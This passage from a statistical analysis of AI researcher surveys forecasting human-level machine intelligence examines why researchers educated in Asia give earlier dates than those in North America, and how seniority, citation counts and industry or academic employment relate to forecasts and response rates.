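A change in regional mix can move the headline year on its own. With exponential curves, the 2016 horizons of 30 and 74 years and a share *p* of respondents from Asia, the aggregate reaches 50% at the time *t* that solves

p × 2^(−t/30) + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/74) = 1/2.

Raising the share educated in Asia from 50% to 70% shortens the time until the whole sample reaches 50% from about 46 years to 38. This example exaggerates the effect because it treats everyone outside Asia as North American, when North Americans were only about a quarter of respondents in 2016. The table adds the two more realistic pairs of horizons from above. Each entry is the number of years until the whole sample reaches 50%.

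| Share educated in Asia | Asia 30, North America 74 | Asia 30, all others 55 (2016) | Asia 18, all others 29 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| 50% | 46 | 40 | 23 |
| 70% | 38 | 36 | 21 |

The headline forecast has become less sensitive to regional mix as the gap in years has shrunk. Raising the Asian share of respondents by 20 percentage points brings the forecast forward by four or five years using the 2016 horizons for Asia and everyone else, but by only about two using the 2023 horizons.

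This also shows that the lower response rate in Asia mattered little in 2023. If 40% of respondents had studied in Asia and they had replied at 84% of the base rate, people who studied in Asia would have made up about 48% of those invited. Correcting for this would make the headline forecast roughly one year earlier. The calculation treats people in Asia and people educated in Asia as the same group, but even a response rate somewhat below 84% of the base rate would change the result little.

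A change in the regional mix of respondents could easily hide a small change in forecasts or look like one. The headline forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. With the 2016 horizons, raising the share of respondents from Asia by ten percentage points would have made it about three years earlier. The nearly unchanged headline therefore doesn't show that forecasts within each region stayed the same. They could have become slightly later while the share of respondents from Asia grew.

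Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-year move in the headline forecast, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 editions. After trimming the extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average 50% answer fell by 12.5 years among people who received the fixed-probabilities version (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4). If each group's horizon had the same ratio to the overall horizon in 2022 as in 2016, respondents educated in Asia were at about 25 years, or 2047. A change in regional mix would then explain the whole move only if everyone in the 2023 sample had been educated in Asia. An increase in the Asian share from 30% to 50% would have accounted for about four of the 13 years.

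Whatever the shares or the shape of the curves, respondents from outside Asia moved their forecasts at least two years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the full sample's forecast for HLMI was 2060. Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates, so the forecast for everyone else must have been 2060 or later. In 2023, respondents from outside Asia put HLMI at most 35 years away, which means 2058 at the latest. The shift was probably much larger than two years. With exponential curves and the same shares as before, their forecast moved from about 2068 to 2052.

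Regional mix is also a poor explanation for the five-year move between 2023 and 2024. If 40% of the 2023 sample had studied in Asia and both groups had kept their 2023 dates, that share would have had to rise to about 90% in 2024 to bring the headline forecast to 2042. The two editions drew on the same six venues, one publication year apart. The lower response rate in 2024 could have made the sample less representative of the people invited, but probably not enough to change the regional mix that much.

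## Proposed explanations of the regional gap

Nobody has established why researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues proposed no cause when they reported the 2016 gap. Published work describes two mechanisms that might contribute, though not as explanations of the regional gap. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may interpret "tasks" and "occupations" differently, which could help explain why HLMI forecasts are so much earlier than FAOL forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

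The other explanations are only logical possibilities. Regions may differ in their mix of employers and subfields, people in Asia may be more optimistic about technology in general, researchers may adopt the views of those around them, or North Americans may remember more failed predictions.

A good explanation has to fit three findings besides the 44-year figure: the gap appeared in every survey from 2016 to 2023, it was much wider for some jobs than for others, and Europeans' forecasts fell between those of Asians and North Americans in both published regressions.

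### Career stage, employer and subfield

The regional gap could exist because a larger share of respondents from Asia belong to some group that gives early dates in every region. If so, adjusting for membership of that group should shrink the gap. But the gap did not shrink when the 2016 regression adjusted for seniority and citations, or when the 2019 regression also adjusted for type of workplace.

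Neither regression includes subfield, but the differences between broad subfields look too small to explain much of the regional gap. Grace and colleagues compare their result with a 2017 survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. In that survey, the median date for an even chance of a similar milestone was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, or 48 and 44 years away. Even if all the North Americans had been roboticists and none of the Asians had, subfield alone would have produced a regional ratio of only 1.09.

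Finer divisions of the field could matter more. For example, people who train large neural networks may expect faster progress than people who prove theorems about learning algorithms, but the 2016 paper does not give forecasts for such groups.

### Readings of the question

Respondents from Asia might understand "every task" more loosely than North Americans do, perhaps as most tasks or as tasks done at a computer. Grace and colleagues say that when they tested their questions, it seemed possible that people include physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. They also suspect that some respondents took FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, although the question is only about feasibility.

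If loose readings of "task" were more common among respondents from Asia, the regional gap should be wider for HLMI than for FAOL. In 2016 it was, with ratios of 2.5 for HLMI and 1.6 for FAOL. On the log scale, the FAOL gap is about half as large as the HLMI gap, so different readings of "task" could account for up to half of the HLMI gap. This estimate is generous, because only about 50 people from the two regions answered the FAOL question, and a difference at least this large between the two ratios would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

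The 2019 survey used a weaker definition that did not require "every task," so respondents had less reason to wonder how literally to take "every." Those from Asia still gave earlier dates, which also suggests that loose readings don't fully explain the gap.

Another possibility is that researchers in the two regions react differently to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. If their forecasts agreed under one framing, the ratio under the other would have to be about eight to produce an average of 2.9. Different reactions could widen the gap somewhat under one framing, but it is hard to believe that they create it.

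### Optimism about technology

People in Asia may be more optimistic about technology, and researchers may share that attitude. If this optimism made respondents shorten all their forecasts in the same proportion, the regional ratio would be about the same for every job. In 2016 it varied a lot between jobs, though much of that could be noise. The ratio for truck drivers, 1.04, fits this explanation worst. If the true ratio were the same for truck drivers as for HLMI, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. But truck driving is also the most extreme of five rows, so this is weaker evidence than a 3% probability would normally be.

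Surveys of the public seem to support the optimism explanation at first. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), presents a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in March and April 2025 among 23,216 adults in 30 countries. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about products and services that use AI, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In China, 78% thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% across all countries.

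However, a researcher can expect AI to bring benefits and still think HLMI is a century away, or think it is 15 years away and dread it. The question about profound change does concern speed, but wider use of existing tools would be enough to change people's lives, whereas HLMI requires machines that outperform human workers at every task.

Answers about employment even show the opposite pattern. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in India, Japan and South Korea expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, whereas 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expect it to eliminate jobs. These figures deserve some caution, because the chart that Stanford HAI cites for them shows a different question. Anyone who thinks that machines will soon do every task better and more cheaply than people should expect job losses, so on this question the North American public's answers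 are the ones that fit short timelines.

It is also unclear how much more enthusiastic about AI the Chinese public is than the American public. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in China, questions sweeping claims of a gap. It notes that 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to a question about AI in the 2019 World Risk Poll. In another survey, only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies using facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans.

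Public attitudes can also change quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people in India who said that AI made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points. The ratio between researchers' forecasts stayed roughly stable for seven years, so public attitudes seem unlikely to explain it.

Some evidence connects optimism with earlier forecasts. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts in the United States expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. In a separate forecasting panel, experts predicted much faster progress than the public did. However, experts' greater knowledge of AI could explain both their optimism and their expectation of faster progress.

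Among the researchers themselves, optimism about outcomes corresponds poorly to early timelines. In 2023, respondents from Asia gave higher median probabilities than North Americans to both an extremely good outcome from HLMI and human extinction from AI. If optimism explains the regional gap, it must be a narrower belief that technical problems will be solved quickly, which none of the public surveys measures.

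### Surveys conducted in China

If researchers in Asia generally expect human-level AI early, surveys there should show it. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of 1,032 people in China between 18 May and 14 July 2021. Anyone could take part, as the survey was shared publicly and through the messaging app WeChat. About 14% of participants were AI scholars, and another 15% worked in AI research and development. "Strong AI" meant AI that matches or surpasses people in all aspects of intelligence.

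Most participants thought strong AI would take more than ten years, so their forecasts were not especially early. The most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120." Only about 5% of the 63 participants with honors from Chinese AI and computing organizations thought autonomous AI could reach the human level before 2030.

Zeng and Sun's comparison doesn't support their conclusion that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere. They note that 88% of their AI participants chose a date up to and including "after 2120," and compare this with the years 2109 and 2118 from Walsh's survey. Walsh's years are the median dates by which experts saw a 90% chance of human-level AI. The 88% includes everyone who chose any date, even one centuries away, so it measures how many participants think strong AI will ever arrive.

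The survey can't show whether Chinese researchers forecast earlier or later dates than researchers elsewhere. The most popular answer was 29 years away, close to the 28 years that respondents educated in China gave in 2016. But Zeng and Sun do not report a median, which could be much later because so many respondents chose "after 2120." They also did not ask anyone outside China, so differences in wording and recruitment between surveys could hide a regional gap or create a false one.

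The survey shows that favorable attitudes can coexist with fairly distant forecasts. About 77% of participants thought people should develop strong AI, even though 68% thought it would endanger human existence. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports similarly positive attitudes, with 80% of students agreeing that AI will do more good than harm and 7.5% believing that the harms could outweigh the benefits. Its findings concern benefits and harms, so they can't confirm that students in China expect human-level AI early.

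### Origin and present surroundings

Researchers may keep the expectations they formed where they grew up and studied, or they may adopt the views of their current colleagues. Those who moved from Asia to North America should still give early dates in the first case, and dates similar to those of other researchers in North America in the second.

The two explanations can in principle be separated, because so many researchers have moved. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers, sampled from the same six venues as the 2023 ESPAI, and asked both where they came from and where they lived.

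| Region | Came from there | Live there |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 265 | 98 |
| Europe | 177 | 178 |
| North America | 82 | 244 |

Grouping researchers by where they live would produce very different groups from grouping them by origin. At least 167 of the 265 researchers of Asian origin (63%) lived outside Asia, a minimum that assumes everyone living in Asia also came from there. By the same reasoning, at least two-thirds of those living in North America came from other regions.

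Surroundings alone are unlikely to explain the 2016 gap. Suppose that 63% of the respondents educated in Asia had left Asia by then and had all adopted the North American forecast of 74 years. With exponential curves, those who stayed would need to give HLMI an even chance within eight years for the whole group's forecast to be 30 years. If those who left had instead adopted the average forecast outside Asia, about 55 years, those who stayed would still need a forecast of about 12 years. With the estimated 2023 horizons, the same calculation gives a forecast of about nine years for those who stayed.

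Zeng and Sun found no sign of such extreme expectations among people in China. They sampled a different kind of participant, and the share of researchers who had left Asia by 2016 may have been below 63%. Still, it seems likely that people who moved kept at least part of an earlier outlook, or that those who chose to move already differed from those who stayed.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked for forecasts, but of when AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Somebody could expect machines to outperform people at every task without ever having experiences. The regression analysis of these forecasts includes age, gender, religiosity, political views and how often respondents use generative AI, but not region, so it cannot separate origin from residence even for this event.

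The one predictor that mattered in that regression was how often researchers used generative AI. More frequent users expected AI with subjective experience sooner, with a median date of 2043 among those who used it more than once a day and 2050 among those who used it about once a week. This suggests one way that surroundings could affect forecasts. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of employees in India and China regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. If frequent use also leads researchers to expect HLMI sooner, and if AI researchers' habits differ in the same way, differences in use could have added to the gap in recent surveys. They can't explain the 2016 gap, because today's generative AI tools did not exist then.

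### Who publishes and who replies

The regional gap could come from differences in who publishes at the surveyed venues or in who answers the survey email. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the concern that optimists are over-represented in general. This would create a regional gap only if the over-representation were stronger in Asia than in North America.

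Selection at the reply stage would need to be very strong to explain the gap. If the regions held the same views in 2016 and individual forecasts varied as much as the regression suggests, then to produce a ratio of 2.9, a person from Asia would have to be about 1.7 times as likely to reply as another who expected to wait twice as long, with no such tendency among North Americans. That is hard to reconcile with an invitation that did not mention the survey's subject. Some people may have quit after seeing the questions, but this would explain the gap only if they did so very selectively.

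Incentives might matter more in later editions of the survey. In 2023, the payment service did not allow some participants to receive rewards. People who reply without payment may be unusually interested in the future of AI and could therefore have unusual timelines. This effect could only have changed the size of the regional gap, because Grace and colleagues had already found one in 2016.

Selection at the publishing stage is harder to rule out. Researchers from Asia who published at the leading machine learning conferences in 2015 may have been unusually confident in the field, while a broader range of North Americans published there. If so, the gap should have narrowed as more researchers from Asia joined. Respondents from Asia made up 31% of the 2016 survey and 49% of the one by Dreksler and colleagues, although the first figure is based on place of undergraduate study and the second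 on self-reported origin. Over roughly the same period, the ratio of other respondents' forecast horizon to that of respondents from Asia fell from about 1.8 to 1.6, though the first number is very uncertain. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since it also predicts a small decline.

A late median among AI researchers in China who do not publish at these conferences would suggest that the conferences attract people who forecast early dates. The survey by Zeng and Sun would have been a good test of this if it had used the ESPAI question, but its published results do not show whether this is the case.

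### Failed predictions and public debate

AI research has gone through several "AI winters," periods when funding and interest fell sharply after ambitious promises failed. North American researchers may have learned from this history to distrust early dates, while many researchers in Asia encountered AI mainly during the recent successes of neural networks. This would explain why the North American forecasts look unusually late.

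Personal experience of an AI winter can't be the main reason for the regional gap, because most respondents were too new to the field. The 2016 respondents had a median of six years in the field, so about half had started in 2010 or later. More senior researchers also did not give detectably later dates. North Americans could have learned caution from their teachers, but the surveys don't record whether students of cautious teachers give later dates.

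Exposure to public debate might also differ by region. Huang Tiejun, a prominent Chinese researcher who later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was already discussing early dates before the 2016 survey. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article in which he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans. One article can't show what most Chinese researchers had read, and similar predictions circulated in English too.

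If unequal exposure to debate caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk after ChatGPT made AI a worldwide topic in late 2022. It remained in the 2023 survey, and may hardly have changed in relative terms. The 2016 questionnaire also asked how much respondents had thought about when HLMI would arrive. About 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal," and 33% answered "a little" or "very little." Comparing these answers by region would be an easy first test of whether exposure differed.

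### Which region has been more accurate

Comparing the accuracy of each region's forecasts would help readers decide which group's forecasts deserve more weight, though it would not explain the gap. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers expected many narrower AI milestones within ten years, so it would eventually be possible to measure how reliable individual experts were. Their paper contains no accuracy scores by region because nearly all of those forecasts were still about the future.

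The HLMI forecasts themselves remain almost untestable after ten years. Assuming exponential curves, the group from Asia gave HLMI about a 21% chance of arriving by 2026, and the North Americans about 9%. If HLMI has not arrived by then, that favors the North American forecast by only about 1.15 to 1.

The job forecasts are slightly more informative. Both groups gave truck driving an even chance of becoming automatable by about 2026, so the outcome can't show which group forecast better. For retail salespeople, respondents from Asia gave an even chance by 2026, while the North American curve implies a chance of about 29% if it is exponential. A standard score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), with lower scores being better. Asia's forecast scores 0.25 either way, while North America's scores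 0.50 if machines can already do the job and 0.08 if they can't. Which forecast scores better therefore depends on a contestable judgment about what machines could be built to do.

The 32 narrower milestones would make a better test, because there are many of them and respondents expected machines to reach 20 within the decade. Between 24 and 52 people forecast each one. If they split by region like the whole sample, a typical milestone had about a dozen forecasts from Asia and ten from North America. That is too few for a useful comparison on one milestone, but researchers could combine scores across all of them. Someone would first have to decide which milestones machines had reached and when. The 2023 survey doesn't settle this, because Grace and colleagues repeated all the old milestones whether or not they thought machines had already reached them.

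### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The remaining explanations are origin, selection, different readings of the question and, to some degree, present surroundings. To distinguish them, a survey would need to ask researchers where they studied, where they live now and when they moved. It should also ask a random half of them the usual HLMI question, and ask the other half when machines will be able to do everything on a fixed list of concrete tasks, including physical ones.

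| If the gap comes from | Researchers from Asia who moved to North America | Gap when everyone dates the same list of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Give the same dates as those who stayed | Remains |
| Present surroundings | Give later dates the longer ago they moved | Remains |
| Different readings of "every task" | Give the same dates as those who stayed, if they keep the reading | Shrinks |
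| Selection of who moves | Differ from those who stayed even just after moving | Remains |

A survey as large as the 2023 edition would have enough respondents to compare movers with stayers. If 40% of its 1,714 HLMI forecasts came from people educated in Asia and 63% of those people had left, there would be about 430 forecasts from movers and 250 from stayers. If opinions varied as much as they did in 2016, a ratio of about 1.2 between the two groups' horizons would be detectable. That is well below the 2023 ratio of 1.6 between everyone else and Asia, so a strong effect of surroundings would be visible.

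This comparison would still leave out everyone who doesn't publish at these conferences. Testing whether selection into the conferences contributes to the regional gap would require asking authors at national AI conferences in China, India and the United States the same questions. If the gap were much smaller among those authors, the leading international conferences would probably be attracting different kinds of people from each region.

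## Career stage and citation count

The surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2023 found no significant difference in forecasts for high-level machine intelligence by seniority or citation count. Senior and highly cited researchers are less likely to respond, but plausible corrections for this move the headline forecast by at most two years.

### The 2016 result

Grace and colleagues split the 2016 respondents into four equal groups by years since starting a PhD, and again by citation count, and drew an aggregate forecast curve for each group. They do not list the year in which each curve reaches a 50% chance of HLMI, but they conclude that neither career stage nor citation count predicts HLMI timelines.

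With 259 forecasts, each quarter would contain about 65 people. If people within a quarter differ as much as people from the same region do, the horizons of two quarters have to differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A gap like the one between Asia and North America would have stood out clearly, but a gap of 20% or 30% would not have.

The regression on individual forecasts gives coefficients of 0.097 for seniority (standard error 0.131) and −0.103 for logged citations (standard error 0.133). Grace and colleagues standardized these inputs, so each coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. An increase of one standard deviation in seniority multiplies the forecast wait by 1.10, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.42. For logged citations, the multiplier is 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 1.17.

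The paper does not report the standard deviations, but one can estimate them from its comparison of respondents with non-respondents. Respondents had spent 2.5 fewer years in the field on average, with a t-statistic of 4.04, which implies

standard deviation ≈ (2.5 / 4.04) / √(1/406 + 1/399) ≈ 9 years.

The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 for logged citations, so one standard deviation is about a ninefold difference in citation count.

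Among researchers with the same number of citations, those nine years further into their careers expected to wait about 10% longer for HLMI, but the data are compatible with anything from 15% shorter to 42% longer. If the less senior researchers put HLMI 45 years away, the more senior ones could put it anywhere from 38 to 64 years away. The "not predictive" result therefore rules out a ratio of 2.9 for this comparison, but not a difference of a decade or more.

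These intervals are wide partly because senior researchers usually have more citations, which makes the effects of seniority and citations hard to separate in a regression. If the two were uncorrelated, each standard error would be about 0.08 in a sample of 211. The actual standard errors are about 0.13, which suggests a correlation of nearly 0.8.

The regression is more informative about people who are both more senior and more cited. The two coefficients nearly cancel, so a researcher who is one standard deviation higher on both traits has a predicted wait 0.99 times as long. The errors in the two coefficients also partly cancel:

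standard error ≈ √(0.131² + 0.133² − 2 × 0.78 × 0.131 × 0.133) ≈ 0.09.

This gives an interval of about 0.84 to 1.18. Even for two researchers three standard deviations apart on both traits, such as a new PhD student and a famous professor 27 years further into their career, the interval is only 0.6 to 1.6. That rules out a gap between the two ends of a typical career as large as the gap between regions.

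The regression could still have missed a difference between mid-career researchers and everyone else, because it models each additional year of seniority as changing the logarithm of the wait by the same amount.

### The later surveys

Zhang and colleagues included years since the undergraduate degree and logged citations in their regressions of the 2019 forecasts. They do not state the units, but the standard errors are consistent with both variables having been standardized. Neither variable was significant, even before Holm's correction.

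The table shows horizon ratios per standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 2019 figures come from the largest model, and the last column averages the two surveys, giving more weight to the more precise result.

| Trait | 2016 | 2019 | Both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.42) | 0.93 (0.79 to 1.11) | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.13) |
| Citations | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.17) | 1.09 (0.87 to 1.36) | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.19) |

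In 2016, more senior researchers gave slightly later dates and more cited researchers gave slightly earlier ones. Both effects reversed in 2019, as one would expect if the true effects were close to zero. The averages are rough because the surveys measured seniority differently and a standard deviation was smaller in 2019. In that survey, it was six or seven years of seniority and a factor of five or six in citations.

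For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts, but they give no coefficients. How informative this result is depends on the sample size. If they used all 1,714 forecasts and opinions varied as much as in 2016, an effect of 6% per standard deviation would have been significant, so the true effect is unlikely to exceed about 12%.

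But the team also looked up the public profiles of 369 respondents and may have used only those people for some comparisons. About 228 of them would have forecast HLMI, roughly as many as in the 2016 regression. In that case, only an effect of about 17% or more would have been significant, and the 2023 result would be little more informative than the earlier ones.

The headline forecasts of 2022 and 2024 combine researchers at all career stages, so they don't show whether forecasts differ by seniority. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers to the 2022 survey. If those include career details, anyone could run the same comparison on another 461 forecasts.

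These analyses all test for a trend across the whole range of citation counts, so they are poorly suited to detecting unusual views among a handful of the most prominent researchers. However, Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI authors separately.

### Seniority and extremely bad outcomes

AI Impacts published a table for the 2023 survey that does show a pattern by seniority, but in forecasts of HLMI's impact rather than its arrival date. Asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that its long-run impact would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The table below shows this percentage for increasingly senior groups.

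| Measure | Lowest cut-off | Middle cut-off | Highest cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 62.3% (100 or more) | 59.0% (1,000 or more) | 56.3% (10,000 or more) |
| Start of PhD | 58.8% (by 2018) | 58.5% (by 2013) | 54.7% (by 2003) |
| Years in current field | 54.4% (5 or more) | 51.4% (10 or more) | 48.0% (20 or more) |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on these answers. This fits the first two rows, but the differences by years in the field are larger. The contrast also looks smaller than it is because the groups in each row overlap, since everyone with 20 years in a field also has at least five. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so if about half of respondents are in the group at 54.4%, the newer half must be at about 61%.

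The result also depends on how seniority is measured. Among people who started a PhD by 2003, and so had been researchers for at least 20 years, 54.7% gave a 5% chance or more, compared with 48.0% of those with 20 years in their current field. The first group includes people who changed fields.

None of this implies that senior researchers expect HLMI later.

### Who replies

Busy, well-known researchers are less likely to answer a survey. The next table compares respondents with random samples of non-respondents. "Typical citations" is the average of the logged citation counts, converted back into a number of citations. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

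| Survey | Measure | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| 2016 | Typical citations | about 365 | about 600 |
| 2016 | Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| 2019 | Typical citations | about 520 | about 850 |
| 2019 | Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| 2019 | Current PhD students | 33% | 20% |

All of these differences are statistically significant when each trait is tested separately. Given the overall response rate of 20%, the last row implies that about 29% of the PhD students contacted in 2019 replied, compared with 17% of everyone else. When Zhang and colleagues put all the traits into one regression, the h-index was the only measure of career stage that still predicted who replied. Because the measures overlap so much, this result is weak evidence about which of them matters.

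In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, or about 10% compared with 15% overall.

Uneven response rates distort a headline forecast only if the groups also hold different views. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology lists gender and undergraduate study in Asia as the main traits associated with differences in both response rate and opinion. Seniority could still have a small effect, so it is useful to calculate how much a 20% difference in horizons would change the headline forecast.

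Given the 2016 survey's response rate of 21%, everyone invited had spent an average of about 10.6 years in the field, two years more than the respondents. If nine more years of seniority made the waits people forecast 20% longer, two more years would make them about 4% longer. The headline forecast would then move from 45 years to 47, or from 2061 to 2063. At the top of the regression's interval, where nine more years of seniority make waits 42% longer, it would move to about 2065.

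The same difference would matter even less in 2023. Suppose that 30% of the invited authors had at least 1,000 citations. If they responded at 69% of the base rate, they would make up about 21% of respondents. If their horizons were also 20% longer than everyone else's and all the curves were exponential, restoring their share to 30% would raise the headline horizon from 24 years to 24.4, a delay of about five months. If half of those invited had that many citations, the delay would be about eight months.

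Differences in response rate would not distort the forecast much even in an extreme case. Suppose again that 30% of invited authors had at least 1,000 citations, but that all of them thought HLMI would never arrive. Correcting for their lower response rate would then move the headline forecast from 24 to about 30 years. The survey's forecast moved by twice as much between 2022 and 2023.

These corrections assume that senior researchers who reply hold the same views as those who don't. The surveys can't test this directly because they have no answers from non-respondents. But AI Impacts reports that only around 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. In 2023 that would be about 490 people, or 3% of those who did not respond. The rest could have judged the survey only by the invitation, which gave its topic as "the future of AI progress," or by what they already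 knew about it. Professors who ignored the invitation may simply have been short of time.

### Predictions within the forecaster's lifetime

According to one popular claim, people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just in time for them to see it. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the "Maes-Garreau law," after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true of AI researchers, older ones would expect shorter waits, because they have less time left to live.

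In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They compared the dates in a collection of recorded AI predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such cluster.

Surveys allow a different test, since they also include people who would never have published a date unprompted. The average 2016 respondent had started a PhD 8.6 years earlier, so was probably about 33, with perhaps 50 years left to live. Someone nine years older would have 41 years left. If both expected HLMI at the end of their lives, the older one's wait would be 18% shorter, a ratio of 0.82. The interval for seniority in the 2016 regression starts at 0.85, so it narrowly excludes that ratio.

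The 2019 data do not exclude the claim. A researcher who finished their first degree six or seven years earlier than average would have about 13% less time left. In the regression, researchers with that much more seniority predicted waits about 7% shorter, with an interval from 21% shorter to 11% longer. The analysts of the 2023 survey would probably have detected an effect as large as the claim predicts if they tested all the HLMI forecasts.

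The overall 2016 forecast is weak support for the claim because it combined very different regional forecasts, even though its 45 years is close to the time a 33-year-old has left to live. The North American group expected a 50% chance of HLMI only after 74 years, when a 33-year-old would be 107.

Comparing junior and senior people in a single survey also mixes the effects of age and generation. Researchers who started in 1990 are older than those who started in 2010, but they learned the subject at a different time too. Following the same people as they age avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues did so with the 49 people who forecast HLMI in both 2016 and 2019. Those who replied when recontacted were about as highly cited as those who didn't, and had started their PhDs only about a year earlier.

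A person who dates HLMI to the end of their own life should give about the same calendar year each time. The panel gave contradictory results on this:

- Among the 27 people who received the fixed-probabilities version, the median wait until an even chance fell from 47 years to 40, so the date moved from 2063 to 2059. This change was far from significant (p = 0.86).
- Among the 22 who received the fixed-years version, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which implies a later date. This change was significant on its own (p = 0.03).

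The panel can't show whether researchers predict later dates for HLMI as they get older, because it includes so few people and the framings gave opposite results. Developments in AI between the two surveys could also have changed their forecasts.

Forecasts have since moved to dates well within most researchers' lifetimes. In the 2024 edition, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years. A 33-year-old would be 51 by then, so someone that age who wanted to live to see HLMI would not need to choose so early a date.

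## Industry against academia

The surveys of conference authors have found no significant difference between industry and academic researchers in when they expect HLMI, but the surveys are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. They also contain little evidence about the few companies that build the most capable models. Leaders of those companies give dates for human-level AI more than a decade earlier than the latest survey's forecast.

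### Comparisons by employer

Grace and colleagues did not publish HLMI forecasts by employer from their 2016 survey. Such a comparison would have been rough, since 21% of respondents worked in industry and they probably made only about 54 of the 259 HLMI forecasts. Their horizons would have had to differ from everyone else's by a factor of about 1.4 for the difference to be statistically significant.

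Zhang and colleagues included workplace in two of their regressions on the 289 forecasts from 2019. The smaller model adjusts for citations, conference and familiarity with AI safety, and the larger one adds region, framing and the other traits. The ratio in the table is academics' horizon divided by everyone else's.

| Model | Coefficient for academic workplace | Standard error | Horizon ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
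|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.087 | 0.174 | 1.09 | 0.78 to 1.53 | 0.62 |
| Larger | 0.176 | 0.177 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.69 | 0.32 |

Academics gave slightly later dates in both models, but neither difference is close to significant. In the larger model, if academics put HLMI 42 years away, similar people outside academia would put it about 35 years away, with an interval from 25 to 50. The 2019 data are therefore consistent with academics' dates being anywhere from 17 years later to eight years earlier than those of similar people outside academia.

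The interval is wide because few respondents worked outside academia. Zhang and colleagues don't give the group sizes for this comparison, but 80% of all their respondents were academics. If the same share applied to these 289 respondents, about 231 would be academics and 58 would work elsewhere.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, industry respondents gave a median 12.75% chance that the consequences of HLMI would be extremely good and a 30% chance that they would be good on balance. The academic medians were 10% and 25%. Both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and, in a separate question, 5% for human extinction.

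"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" does not give dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by employer for 2023. Its check for participation bias included employer, but the only trait it names there as linked to HLMI dates is region of study. A large difference by employer would presumably have been mentioned too.

The size of the difference between industry and academia that could have gone undetected depends on the sample. If a fifth of respondents worked in industry and the team used all 1,714 forecasts, a ratio of about 1.15 would have been significant. If the team used only the 228 or so forecasters whose profiles they had looked up, the ratio would have had to be about 1.5. Portfolio's article on the 2024 edition, which gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, doesn't compare dates by employer.

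### Who is missing from the surveys

People who work only in industry reply to surveys less often. In 2019, 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of a random sample of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues found that this difference remained significant after Holm's correction and in a regression that included the other traits they had collected.

However, almost the same share of respondents (35%) and non-respondents (36%) worked in industry, probably because many respondents had jobs in both industry and academia. If everyone worked in at least one of the two sectors, 15% of respondents and only 4% of non-respondents worked in both. Given the overall response rate of 20%, about 23% of academics replied, compared with about 14% of everyone else.

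In 2023, people in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, or about 9% compared with 15%. Correcting for this would not change the headline forecast much unless industry and academic researchers' views were far apart. Suppose that 35% of invited authors worked in industry, roughly as in 2019, and that all curves were exponential. People in industry would then make up about 21% of respondents. If academics' horizons were 1.19 times as long as theirs, as in the larger 2019 model, restoring the 35% share would bring the forecast forward by about seven months. If academics' horizons were twice as long, it would bring the forecast forward by a little over two years.

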